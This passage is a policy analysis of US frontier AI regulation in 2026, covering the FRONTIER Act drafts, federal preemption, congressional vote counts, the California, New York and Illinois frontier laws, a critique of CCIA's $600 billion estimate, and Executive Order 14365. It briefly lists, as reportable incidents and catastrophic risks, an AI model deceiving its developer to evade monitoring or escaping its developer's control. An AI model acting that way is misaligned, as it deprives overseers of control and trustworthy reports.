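| Sunset | Three years, for the preemption and for the main duties | The preemption clause has no expiry date |

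The July bill relies more than the June draft on what a company spends. A laboratory that spent $1 billion on AI over three years but earned only $20 million a year would have avoided the June draft's main duties, but would count as a large developer under the July bill. However, fewer companies would be subject to review by licensed assessors, because the revenue threshold for that review rises from $500 million a year to more than $5 billion over three years, or about $1.7 billion a year.

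A large developer's auditor checks whether the company followed its own published safety plan. A very large developer's assessor must also judge whether the plan is good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply because an assessor would have to compare, say, faster drug research with a small chance of killing thousands of people, and two competent assessors could easily reach opposite answers.

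The July version shortens the deadline for incident reports from 15 days, which the June draft had in common with Utah's failed bill, to the 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act. The 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company that is slow to notice gets more time. Reportable incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), loss of control over a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

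The July preemption clause is narrower than June's. Rep. Lori Trahan's office had listed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, among the laws the June draft would displace. AB 2013 would probably survive the July bill, which preempts disclosure rules only where they relate to catastrophic risk. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the July clause's targets as California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315.

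The clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but a state might still argue that a duty already in force before Congress acted isn't new. The official summary supports the opposite reading, though a court would have to decide how much weight to give it.

Dropping the three-year limit favours whoever prefers the federal rules to the state laws they replace. Under the June draft, Congress would have had to renew the arrangement or let it lapse, whereas under the July bill, anyone who liked the existing terms could keep them by blocking an amendment. The July bill does let a new Commerce official raise the coverage thresholds without returning to Congress, but not lower them. The official could therefore narrow the law if it came to cover too many models, but could not widen it if dangerous models came to fall below the thresholds.

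The July bill would also let the commerce secretary, acting alone, quickly suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A developer could demand a hearing and later go to court. To try to stop the executive from using other laws for the same purpose, the bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on that ground.

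### The change to a floor

On 19 November 2026, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. Instead of limiting how strict state rules could be, the revised bill would set a federal minimum that states could exceed. By 29 November, she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues, citing *Politico*, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

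Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The election probably explains much of this. She needed a Republican partner to get a hearing in a Republican House, but she won't need one in January. The revised bill may gain support in the House but lose it in the Senate. Companies wanted one set of rules, and under a floor they would still have to follow every stricter state law, so their allies would have much less reason to accept the duties.

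Whichever version she pursues will have to be introduced in the next Congress, because bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends. H.R. 9925 will expire when the new members take office on 3 January 2027.

### Committee jurisdiction

The House divides subjects among standing committees, and a bill normally goes to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it. As The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains, a chair controls hearings and decides which bills reach a vote. AI touches research, defence, education, consumer protection and many other subjects, so a broad AI bill goes before many chairs.

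The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it was split into 11 bills to match the committees' jurisdictions. The bills on research and technology cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". He hoped for a November hearing on the frontier bill and said the bills could be recombined for a floor vote in December.

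Splitting the draft let the easier pieces advance without waiting for the frontier rules, but it also separated the frontier bill from popular provisions on scholarships and fraud. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House still referred the frontier bill to two committees, Energy and Commerce, and Science for the parts within its jurisdiction.

One proposed remedy is a select committee, a special panel on a single subject. Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, declined in October to rule one out. In November, according to a *Semafor* report that Lau and colleagues relay, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. This account is second-hand and includes no names, but the motive is easy to believe. These members have waited at least four years to lead committees, and AI may be the most prominent subject they will handle. Representative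 Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the Science Committee, listed AI among her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, although nothing suggests she was among the objectors.

As of 4 December, senators had not decided whether to create a new committee either, according to AP. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who supported a joint committee of both chambers, had lost the Democratic leadership contest to Chuck Schumer three days earlier. Schumer had not said what he thought of the idea.

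A select panel might not remove much of the obstruction. The House created one on competition with the Chinese Communist Party in 2023 that could investigate and make recommendations but could not send bills to the floor. An AI panel with the same powers would add expertise but leave the standing committee chairs in control of legislation. A panel with authority over bills could replace several veto points with one, which is presumably what the chairs fear.

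Congress also tends to respond to new technology by forming study groups. The House had a bipartisan AI task force, and Jeffries set up a Democratic commission in December 2025. He gave seats on it to the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). In November 2026, more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* observes that earlier working groups produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps. Members may learn a good deal from these groups, but bills still go to the standing committees.

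### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January. Their House total rose to 260 on 3 December, when a recount confirmed a win in Minnesota by just over 300 votes. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* reports that two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December and that Republicans are favoured in both. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

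| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None, with 42 Democrats to spare |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Overriding a veto would take 30 House Republicans, down from 31 before the Minnesota recount. The one-seat change makes little difference because the Senate is the harder chamber. An override would need about one in six Republicans in the House, but one in four in the Senate, or eleven senators.

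Finding four Republican senators looks feasible for some bills. Josh Hawley of Missouri has proposed new liability for AI developers, and in September Cruz expressed hope for a bill by Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that would have developers work with government experts to test models for nuclear and biological dangers. Finding eleven looks less feasible unless an accident or a change in public mood shifts the party. Trump has said he favours "kill switches", which would shut down a system that behaves dangerously, but he opposes rules that might slow the industry, so he might sign a narrow bill but veto a broad one.

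Democrats won't all vote the same way, either. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence). Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Senate Democrats, has proposed a permanent ban. A bill mild enough to attract Cruz may lose members who want a ban, and it would need another Republican vote to replace each Democratic vote it lost.

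Reconciliation offers Democrats only limited help. They could use it to fund government testing with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule would probably exclude audit duties and incident reports, and Trump could veto the bill. Attaching AI rules to a defence bill might work better, since a president is reluctant to reject military spending. But Trump vetoed the defence authorisation in December 2020, partly because it left Section 230 in place. Congress overrode him with large majorities of both parties, but a defence bill carrying disputed AI rules might not get that much support.

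### Did a minority block these proposals?

The theory of required agreement suggests that a minority can stop a law that most members want. The moratorium is a poor example of this. Reconciliation had removed the filibuster and the president wanted the policy, but nearly the whole Senate rejected it, so a lower voting threshold wouldn't have saved it. Tsebelis would still count the Senate as a veto player here, because it refused a clause the House had passed.

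The filibuster's role in the other cases is hard to measure. The threat of one may have kept preemption out of the 2025 defence bill. The FRONTIER Act never reached the Senate. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor, where no filibuster exists. House leaders may hold back bills they expect to fail in the Senate, but they would also do so if their own members disagreed or had other priorities.

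There is stronger direct evidence of disagreement over content. The leaders of the Democratic AI commission rejected the June draft, although a Democrat had co-written it. The two lawmakers who wrote the FRONTIER Act now differ on preemption, its central bargain. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should include. Liccardo identified disclosure and outside audits as common ground, since both large developers and safety advocates support them. But preemption divides the people who might otherwise vote for those requirements.

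Competition for time is also a plausible cause. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) describes a 100-day agenda built around living costs and oversight of the administration, with early votes on health care. It doesn't list AI safety. Lack of public interest is now a less plausible cause, since 64% of Americans said in a September AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast.

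The new Congress should help distinguish between these explanations. If the House passes a frontier bill and 56 to 59 senators vote to end debate on it, a minority will have blocked it. If both chambers pass a bill and Congress fails to override a veto, the president and a minority in at least one chamber will have blocked it. But Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, so if the House passes none, the more likely causes will be Democrats' disagreements, committees or priorities.

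## How state frontier AI laws spread, and what their differences cost

Three states enacted frontier AI laws while Congress debated whether to displace such laws. Governor Newsom of California signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, Governor Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December, and Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed S.B. 315 on 6 July 2026. Companies say they want Congress to preempt state laws mainly to avoid a patchwork, meaning different state rules for the same company or product. Lawyers who advise those companies disagree about whether these three laws form one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as an addition to "an emerging patchwork", while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common regulatory model shared by all three states. The texts of the laws mostly support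 the second description, because legislators in each state copied heavily from the others.

### From S.B. 1047 to S.B. 53

State Senator Scott Wiener's S.B. 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, along with some modified versions of existing models. According to CSIS, the bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and companies that rent out computing clusters to verify their customers' identities. It also placed obligations on outside auditors. The shutdown requirement, often called a kill switch, was among the most disputed parts. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

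In his veto message, Newsom gave a different reason. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous. He then commissioned a report from a group of experts, who published it in June 2025 and recommended transparency, testing by independent evaluators, and protection for employees who report dangers.

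Wiener's next bill, S.B. 53, drew on that report. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. In July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. They also dropped a clause directing the attorney general to propose rules for smaller developers if those developers became dangerous. The state Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

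The law Newsom signed does little to answer his stated objection to S.B. 1047, that it overlooked small, specialised models. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves most duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company with a dangerous specialised model would still escape it. It comes closest to answering him by directing the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, a provision the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) lists among the law's main features. The burden on companies changed far more, because the law dropped the kill switch and the duties on computing companies. Newsom may have been sincere about small models, but a bill's burden on companies seems to be a better predictor of whether he will sign it than its coverage.

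The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert help with a biological or similar weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

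The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model's weights, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. Companies choose the content. The attorney general can seek a fine from a company that breaks its own framework, so a company that makes vague promises faces less risk of a fine than one that makes precise promises. A company may also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

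### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before S.B. 53 became law, and the New York bill was considerably stricter. According to CSIS, its early text would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models, required outside evaluation and protected whistleblowers. It also covered some cheap "distilled" models, which are trained on a larger model's outputs. Legislators probably had in mind R1, the low-cost model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

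Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would then amend it, a common New York practice known as a chapter amendment. The amendments removed all four of those provisions. They also replaced a test of training cost with California's revenue test, lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to California's 50, and added loss of control to the list of risks. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days.

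Illinois legislators then copied from both California and New York. The ten subjects in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* appear in the same order as California's and in almost the same words, and the definitions match just as closely. One of the few changes is the extra word "researching" in an exemption for models that a developer shares for testing. Legislators who had reached similar conclusions independently would not have written such similar sentences. The act's 72-hour deadline comes from New York.

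Illinois mainly adds a yearly audit, starting in 2028. A large developer must hire an independent auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Since the company still writes the framework, an auditor could find that it fully complied with a weak one.

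The next table compares the enacted laws. The Illinois penalties and start dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
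| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | Similar, but without whistleblower protections | Similar to California's, plus the audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for such a risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours for such a risk |
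| Independent audit | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Optional, with a similar disclosure | Required every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

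The largest fine, $3 million, is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the main rules cover. Developers will probably worry more about bad publicity.

California took up audits again in September 2026, when Newsom signed two more bills. S.B. 813 sets up a voluntary system in which independent verification organisations assess AI models under standards that the state oversees. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence, as CIO Dive reports. FastDemocracy's *AB 1405* (2025) shows that the registry bill had passed the Assembly in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back that August. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire outside assessors. But developers will need auditors by 2028 to comply with Illinois law, and California's registry could help them find some.

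*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls S.B. 813 the first law of its kind in the nation. That is doubtful, since CSIS had reported by June that Virginia and Connecticut had enacted the independent verification model.

### What nine frameworks have in common

CSIS compared nine attempts to govern frontier AI: the three enacted state laws, the vetoed S.B. 1047, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the European Union's code of practice for large models, the commitments that 20 AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a model law that Anthropic proposed.

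All nine documents call for a developer to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess its model's dangerous capabilities, and take steps to reduce the risk. All except Anthropic's proposal also call for security measures such as protecting model weights. Every document except the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments includes whistleblower protections.

The documents differ much more on which models and which harms they cover. The Michigan bill uses spending thresholds instead of 10^26 operations. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computation if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the past year, which might include cheap but capable models like DeepSeek's. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is lower and covers many more models. CSIS cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of three models above 10^26 operations in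 May 2026 and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The true numbers are probably higher because developers rarely publish their training computation.

American bills mostly cover only weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control. The EU code adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, and its definition of a serious incident includes a single death. Reporting deadlines vary too. The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days for some other harms, whereas the Michigan bill would let developers decide whether and how to report. The text passed by the Illinois legislature sets a 72-hour deadline, although CSIS groups Illinois with the states that allow 15 days.

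The four measures may be inadequate despite the agreement on them. CSIS calls them the minimum that all the parties could accept, and cites ratings by the non-profit SaferAI in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management.

### Why legislatures copied

Many of the same people worked on these texts. Wiener wrote both of California's frontier bills, and the April 2025 draft of the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB1405* (2025) lists him as a co-author of the auditor registry. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote Newsom's expert report and helped lead the group that drafted the transparency part of the EU code. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, publicly supported S.B. 1047 and then chaired the code's working group on reducing technical risks. CSIS reports that legislators in different states coordinated their work and that many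 of the same advocacy groups took part, some with the same funders.

The governors' vetoes are a better explanation than shared drafters for why the milder version won. Shared drafters explain how wording spread from one state to another, but Bengio and Wiener both wanted something stronger than S.B. 53. After September 2024, supporters of frontier regulation knew that a strict bill could pass California's legislature and still be vetoed. Once Newsom signed S.B. 53, they also had a text that a Democratic governor of a state with many AI companies had accepted. Hochul could ask for similar terms, and legislators who wanted a law had good reason to agree. CSIS suggests that the signed text had a "lock-in effect", with New York's act and the Massachusetts bill quickly becoming more like it.

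The companies also preferred the milder text. According to S.B. 53's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required what they were already doing. The same few companies lobbied in each state, and both California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation after industry opposition. A developer that already complies with S.B. 53 loses little when another state adopts the same text, and would much rather have that state copy the law than write a new one.

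Company preferences can't be the whole explanation, because Illinois made audits compulsory. LegiScan classes the Illinois bill as broadly bipartisan (*IL SB0315*), whereas S.B. 53 had only Democratic sponsors. Copying everything else may have made the audit requirement easier to pass, since legislators had only one large new duty to defend.

Some legislators also wanted uniformity for its own sake. Maggie Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois describes their aim as a national standard created by states, and reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. At the signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald. Congress also has less reason to preempt state laws that already agree. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes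 the three laws as apparently coordinated, and predicts that many companies will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are.

### How many state AI laws bind frontier developers

People who complain of a patchwork often cite the number of state AI bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills introduced. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts over 1,200 bills, and both it and the Institute for Law & AI count almost 150 laws.

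Much of the difference may come from timing. CCIA published its count in late November but took it from a list that the National Conference of State Legislatures had last updated on 10 July. By that date, California legislators had introduced 56 bills and enacted 3, while Texas legislators had introduced 80 and enacted 12. Texas looks like the busier regulator partly because its session had finished, whereas California's governor signs most bills in the autumn. Trackers also have to decide what counts as an AI bill and whether to count matching bills in two chambers once or twice.

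CCIA's count of 131 laws cannot include S.B. 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, or the RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December. In a full-year count, they would be two of almost 150 laws, or a little over 1%. The Illinois act brings the number of frontier laws to three.

The larger total still matters to other companies. A business that uses AI to screen job applicants or set insurance prices may face several different state laws, though the frontier acts don't apply to it. Connecticut's S.B. 5, a broad AI law from 2026, is one of these other laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that Governor Ned Lamont signed it even though CCIA had warned of fragmentation and asked him to veto it. Some of these laws may well conflict, which would be a reason to preempt them rather than the frontier acts.

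### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA claims in a paper that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. The association lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Its interest in the result is a reason to check the calculation, which has two parts.

The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA starts with $1.3 trillion in federal spending on professional services over ten years. It assumes that AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive and that preemption would increase adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. This calculation is correct only if preemption raises the share of workers using AI by 20 percentage points. If adoption instead rises by 20% from a low base, the saving is smaller.

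The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts from an estimate by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. CCIA phases the gain in over ten years and assumes the government collects 17.3% of it in tax.

CCIA's comparison is flawed because it adds the full 1.5% to official forecasts if there is preemption and nothing if there isn't. This credits preemption with the entire economic benefit of AI, as if state laws would otherwise prevent all of it. CCIA's text argues only that, without preemption, adoption would probably slow enough to push most of AI's domestic benefits beyond the ten-year budget window.

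The estimate depends almost entirely on the share of AI's economic gain that state laws would block or delay, but CCIA gives no figure or evidence for that share. If the laws blocked a fifth of the gain, which is close to what CCIA assumes for federal contractors, the extra tax would fall from $561 billion to $112 billion, and the total to about $151 billion. If they blocked 5%, the extra tax would be $28 billion. If they delayed more than half of the gain past 2035, as CCIA suggests, it would be over $280 billion.

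An earlier paper by the same economist shows how much the total can change for reasons that have little to do with state laws. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion. Over the next six months, the estimated saving on contracts fell from $65 billion to $39 billion because CCIA lowered its figure for AI's effect on productivity from 25% to 15%. The estimated tax gain rose from $204 billion to $561 billion because CCIA used a different forecast of AI's effect on growth.

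Both papers also leave out any benefit from the state laws that preemption would remove. If one of those laws prevented a costly accident or fraud, the calculation should include the cost of repealing it. And because the estimate treats state AI laws as a single group, we can't use it to work out what the three frontier acts cost.

### Evidence from federal agencies

*Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) provides better evidence on the cost of divided regulation. It examines what happens to companies when several federal agencies regulate the same subject. The study used a text-analysis program to sort the contents of the Federal Register, the government's daily record of its rules and notices, from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics.

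They then measured how widely each topic was spread among agencies. They squared each agency's share of the words on a topic, added the squares and subtracted the sum from 1. If one agency wrote 95% of the words and another wrote 5%, the score is 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²), or about 0.1. If three agencies wrote a third each, it is about 0.67. A company's score is the average of the topic scores, weighted by how much of its annual report each topic takes up.

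The study used 60,573 yearly observations of public companies to compare each company with itself over time and with others in its industry. It also controlled for the quantity of regulation, because a subject that attracts many agencies probably attracts many rules as well.

Companies did worse after their scores rose. In the 2022 working paper by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, a one-standard-deviation increase in score (a typical difference between observations) was associated with overhead costs that were 3.8% of a standard deviation higher, or about $1 more a year for every $100 of a company's assets. Productivity fell by 3.2% of a standard deviation and profitability by about 5%. Fewer companies entered the affected industries and more left. The published version adds that small firms in particular became more likely to leave.

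The effects were weaker where agencies wrote their rules together. In the working paper, the effect on overhead costs was about a fifth smaller for companies whose main topics were mostly covered in joint documents. The study concludes that duplicate and inconsistent requirements both raise companies' costs, and that inconsistent ones raise them more.

These results support industry's general claim that divided regulation is expensive, even when the total amount of regulation stays the same. But the study doesn't estimate the cost of state AI laws. It covers federal agencies and publicly traded companies, while several leading AI developers were private for most of their history. It is also observational, so something else may have raised both fragmentation and costs, although the results held up in several checks.

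The finding on joint rules is probably the most useful for frontier AI. Three states with nearly identical definitions resemble agencies that coordinate, so most of the cost should come from duplication. A developer can write and publish one safety framework for all three states but must report incidents to three sets of officials.

### How much of the patchwork complaint survives

A company can meet the main duties of all three frontier acts at once, so those duties don't conflict in the strict sense. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. The Illinois deadline runs from when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and California's runs from discovery. The developer can count from the earlier date and correct its report later, which both laws allow. An audit done for Illinois doesn't break any New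 York rule.

California and Illinois also tried to limit future differences. Each state's law restricts or bars local regulation in this field, so a developer need not follow separate rules in Chicago or San Francisco. Both laws also let developers meet the incident-reporting duty, but no other duty, by complying with a federal rule, once one exists that state officials accept as equivalent.

Small firms have a stronger complaint about state AI law in general. Complying with a law has fixed costs, such as hiring a lawyer to read it, which a large company can spread over more sales. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a survey in which 65% of small businesses worried about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. The survey measured worry rather than cost, but the worry is reasonable because small firms tend to leave industries with fragmented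 regulation. Crenshaw also mentions a California rule on algorithms projected to cost more than half a billion dollars. That is the cost of one strict rule, and a national version could cost businesses even more.

The frontier acts exempt small firms from most requirements. A company with revenue below $500 million does not need a safety framework or an audit. If it trains a model above the threshold, it must still publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. Few small companies could afford to train such a model, though this may change as computation gets cheaper.

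Convergence among state laws does little to answer another industry objection. If developers everywhere follow the strictest of three similar laws, legislators in California, New York and Illinois in effect set policy for people in Texas and Florida, who can't vote them out. The three states' influence grows as they agree more. For now the effect on other states is modest, because publishing a framework or reporting an incident doesn't change what a customer in Texas can buy. The deployment ban in the early version of the RAISE Act might have, because a developer barred from releasing a model in New York could have delayed or altered it everywhere.

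The state laws may also diverge. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to its law's definitions every year from 2027, and Illinois officials must make their own recommendations from 2029. Each legislature will then decide what to adopt. Michigan could also adopt a different threshold. Even if today's laws are easy to reconcile, a company can reasonably want Congress to settle the matter before they diverge. Federal pressure has already held back some states, including Colorado and Utah, but developers can't be sure what the others will do.

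In January 2026, a coalition of groups signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which asks Congress to preempt certain state AI laws for a limited period while it develops a lasting national framework. Congress might never finish that framework. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, argues that the real choice is between state laws and almost no lasting federal AI law. That was still the choice in December 2026. Preempting the three acts without replacing them would save developers the cost of an audit and some duplicate reports, but it would also remove their legal duty to publish a safety framework and follow it.

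## How presidents act without a statute, and what limits them

A Congress that can't agree on a law usually can't agree to overrule the president either. In the worked example of the gridlock interval, the president's ideal point is 2, and Congress can't replace any policy between 3.33 and 6. Suppose policy is at 4 and the president can change it by himself. If he lowers it to 3.33, Congress can't respond. If he lowers it to 2, two-thirds of members would rather have 4.67 and can override his veto to get it, so he does best by stopping at 3.33.

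A president needs an existing statute or a constitutional power to act, and Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. Trump's officials have therefore relied on statutes about exports, government purchasing and consumer deception, both to weaken state AI laws and to restrict developers directly. Courts can rule that those statutes don't authorize these actions.

### The order against state AI laws

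Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after the second attempt to pass a moratorium had failed in Congress. The text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives four officials separate jobs:

- The attorney general has 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary has 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and to make states with such laws ineligible for part of the BEAD broadband money.
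- The chairman of the FTC has 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".
- The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. His 90 days start when Commerce publishes its list.

The order also directs two White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. Those exemptions apply only to the draft bill, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law.

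An executive order binds the people who work for the president but not the states, so each job in this order depends on a power that someone else holds. The broadband condition closely resembles the clause that the Senate had removed by a vote of 99 to 1 five months earlier. Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, but an agency can impose only the conditions that a statute allows, so the order applies the penalty only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also limits the penalty to money that doesn't pay for building networks. A less noticed clause, which may matter more, directs every agency to consider making its discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws while it receives the money.

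The FCC's job comes closest to the frontier acts in California, New York and Illinois, which mostly impose disclosure and reporting duties. But the FCC regulates communications such as broadcasting and telephone service, and may well lack authority over AI models.

### Preemption without a federal AI law

Lawyers distinguish three kinds of preemption. Express preemption occurs when Congress explicitly displaces state law in a statute, as it would in the FRONTIER Act. Field preemption occurs when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left no room for state rules, even rules that agree with the federal ones. Conflict preemption occurs when a company can't obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

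All three kinds of preemption require a federal law that displaces state law. No federal AI statute expressly preempts the frontier acts, and Congress has regulated AI too little to support a convincing argument for field preemption. A valid agency regulation can also preempt state law, but a president's preference for light rules can't. Congress's failure to legislate therefore makes it easier for a president to act alone, but it also deprives him of his best argument against state laws.

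The order's other main theory doesn't need a federal AI law. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts read this as a limit on the states too. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place a burden on interstate trade that clearly outweighs the local benefit. According to the order, some state AI laws regulate beyond the state's borders. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), about a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs. Nearly all the pork came from other states, so the law in effect regulated how farmers elsewhere kept their animals. The court still upheld it, ruling that effects outside the state don't by themselves make a law invalid.

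A developer that challenged California's S.B. 53 on this ground would probably lose. The act treats Californian and outside companies alike, and the cost of publishing a safety framework is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A state law that forced developers to redesign their models for the whole country would be easier to challenge.

### Colorado and Utah

Colorado's 2024 AI Act placed duties on companies to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a school place or medical care. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the act was due to take effect. It argued that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). The Justice Department asked to join the suit on 24 April, 134 days after Trump signed the order.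 Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) describes this as the department's first intervention against a state AI law.

In its complaint, the department argued that Colorado had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It did not rely on interstate commerce or preemption, the two grounds named in the order. According to the Justice Department, the act required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome by race and sex, yet exempted some discrimination intended to promote diversity. This argument doesn't obviously apply to the frontier acts, which don't regulate discrimination.

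Colorado's legislature replaced the act in May. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that the new law dropped the compulsory bias audits and disclosures and moved the start date to January 2027, and that a federal court had paused enforcement. The wiki is a weaker source than the statute or the court's order. If its account is right, the administration got much of what it wanted without a final ruling on any of its legal theories. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have struck down a state AI law on preemption, interstate commerce or equal protection grounds.

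xAI's free-speech argument is a more serious threat to the frontier acts than the Justice Department's argument. Those acts oblige companies to publish safety plans, and the order tells Commerce to look for state laws that compel speech unconstitutionally. Courts often let governments require factual statements from businesses, however, and a company's account of its own safety tests may qualify.

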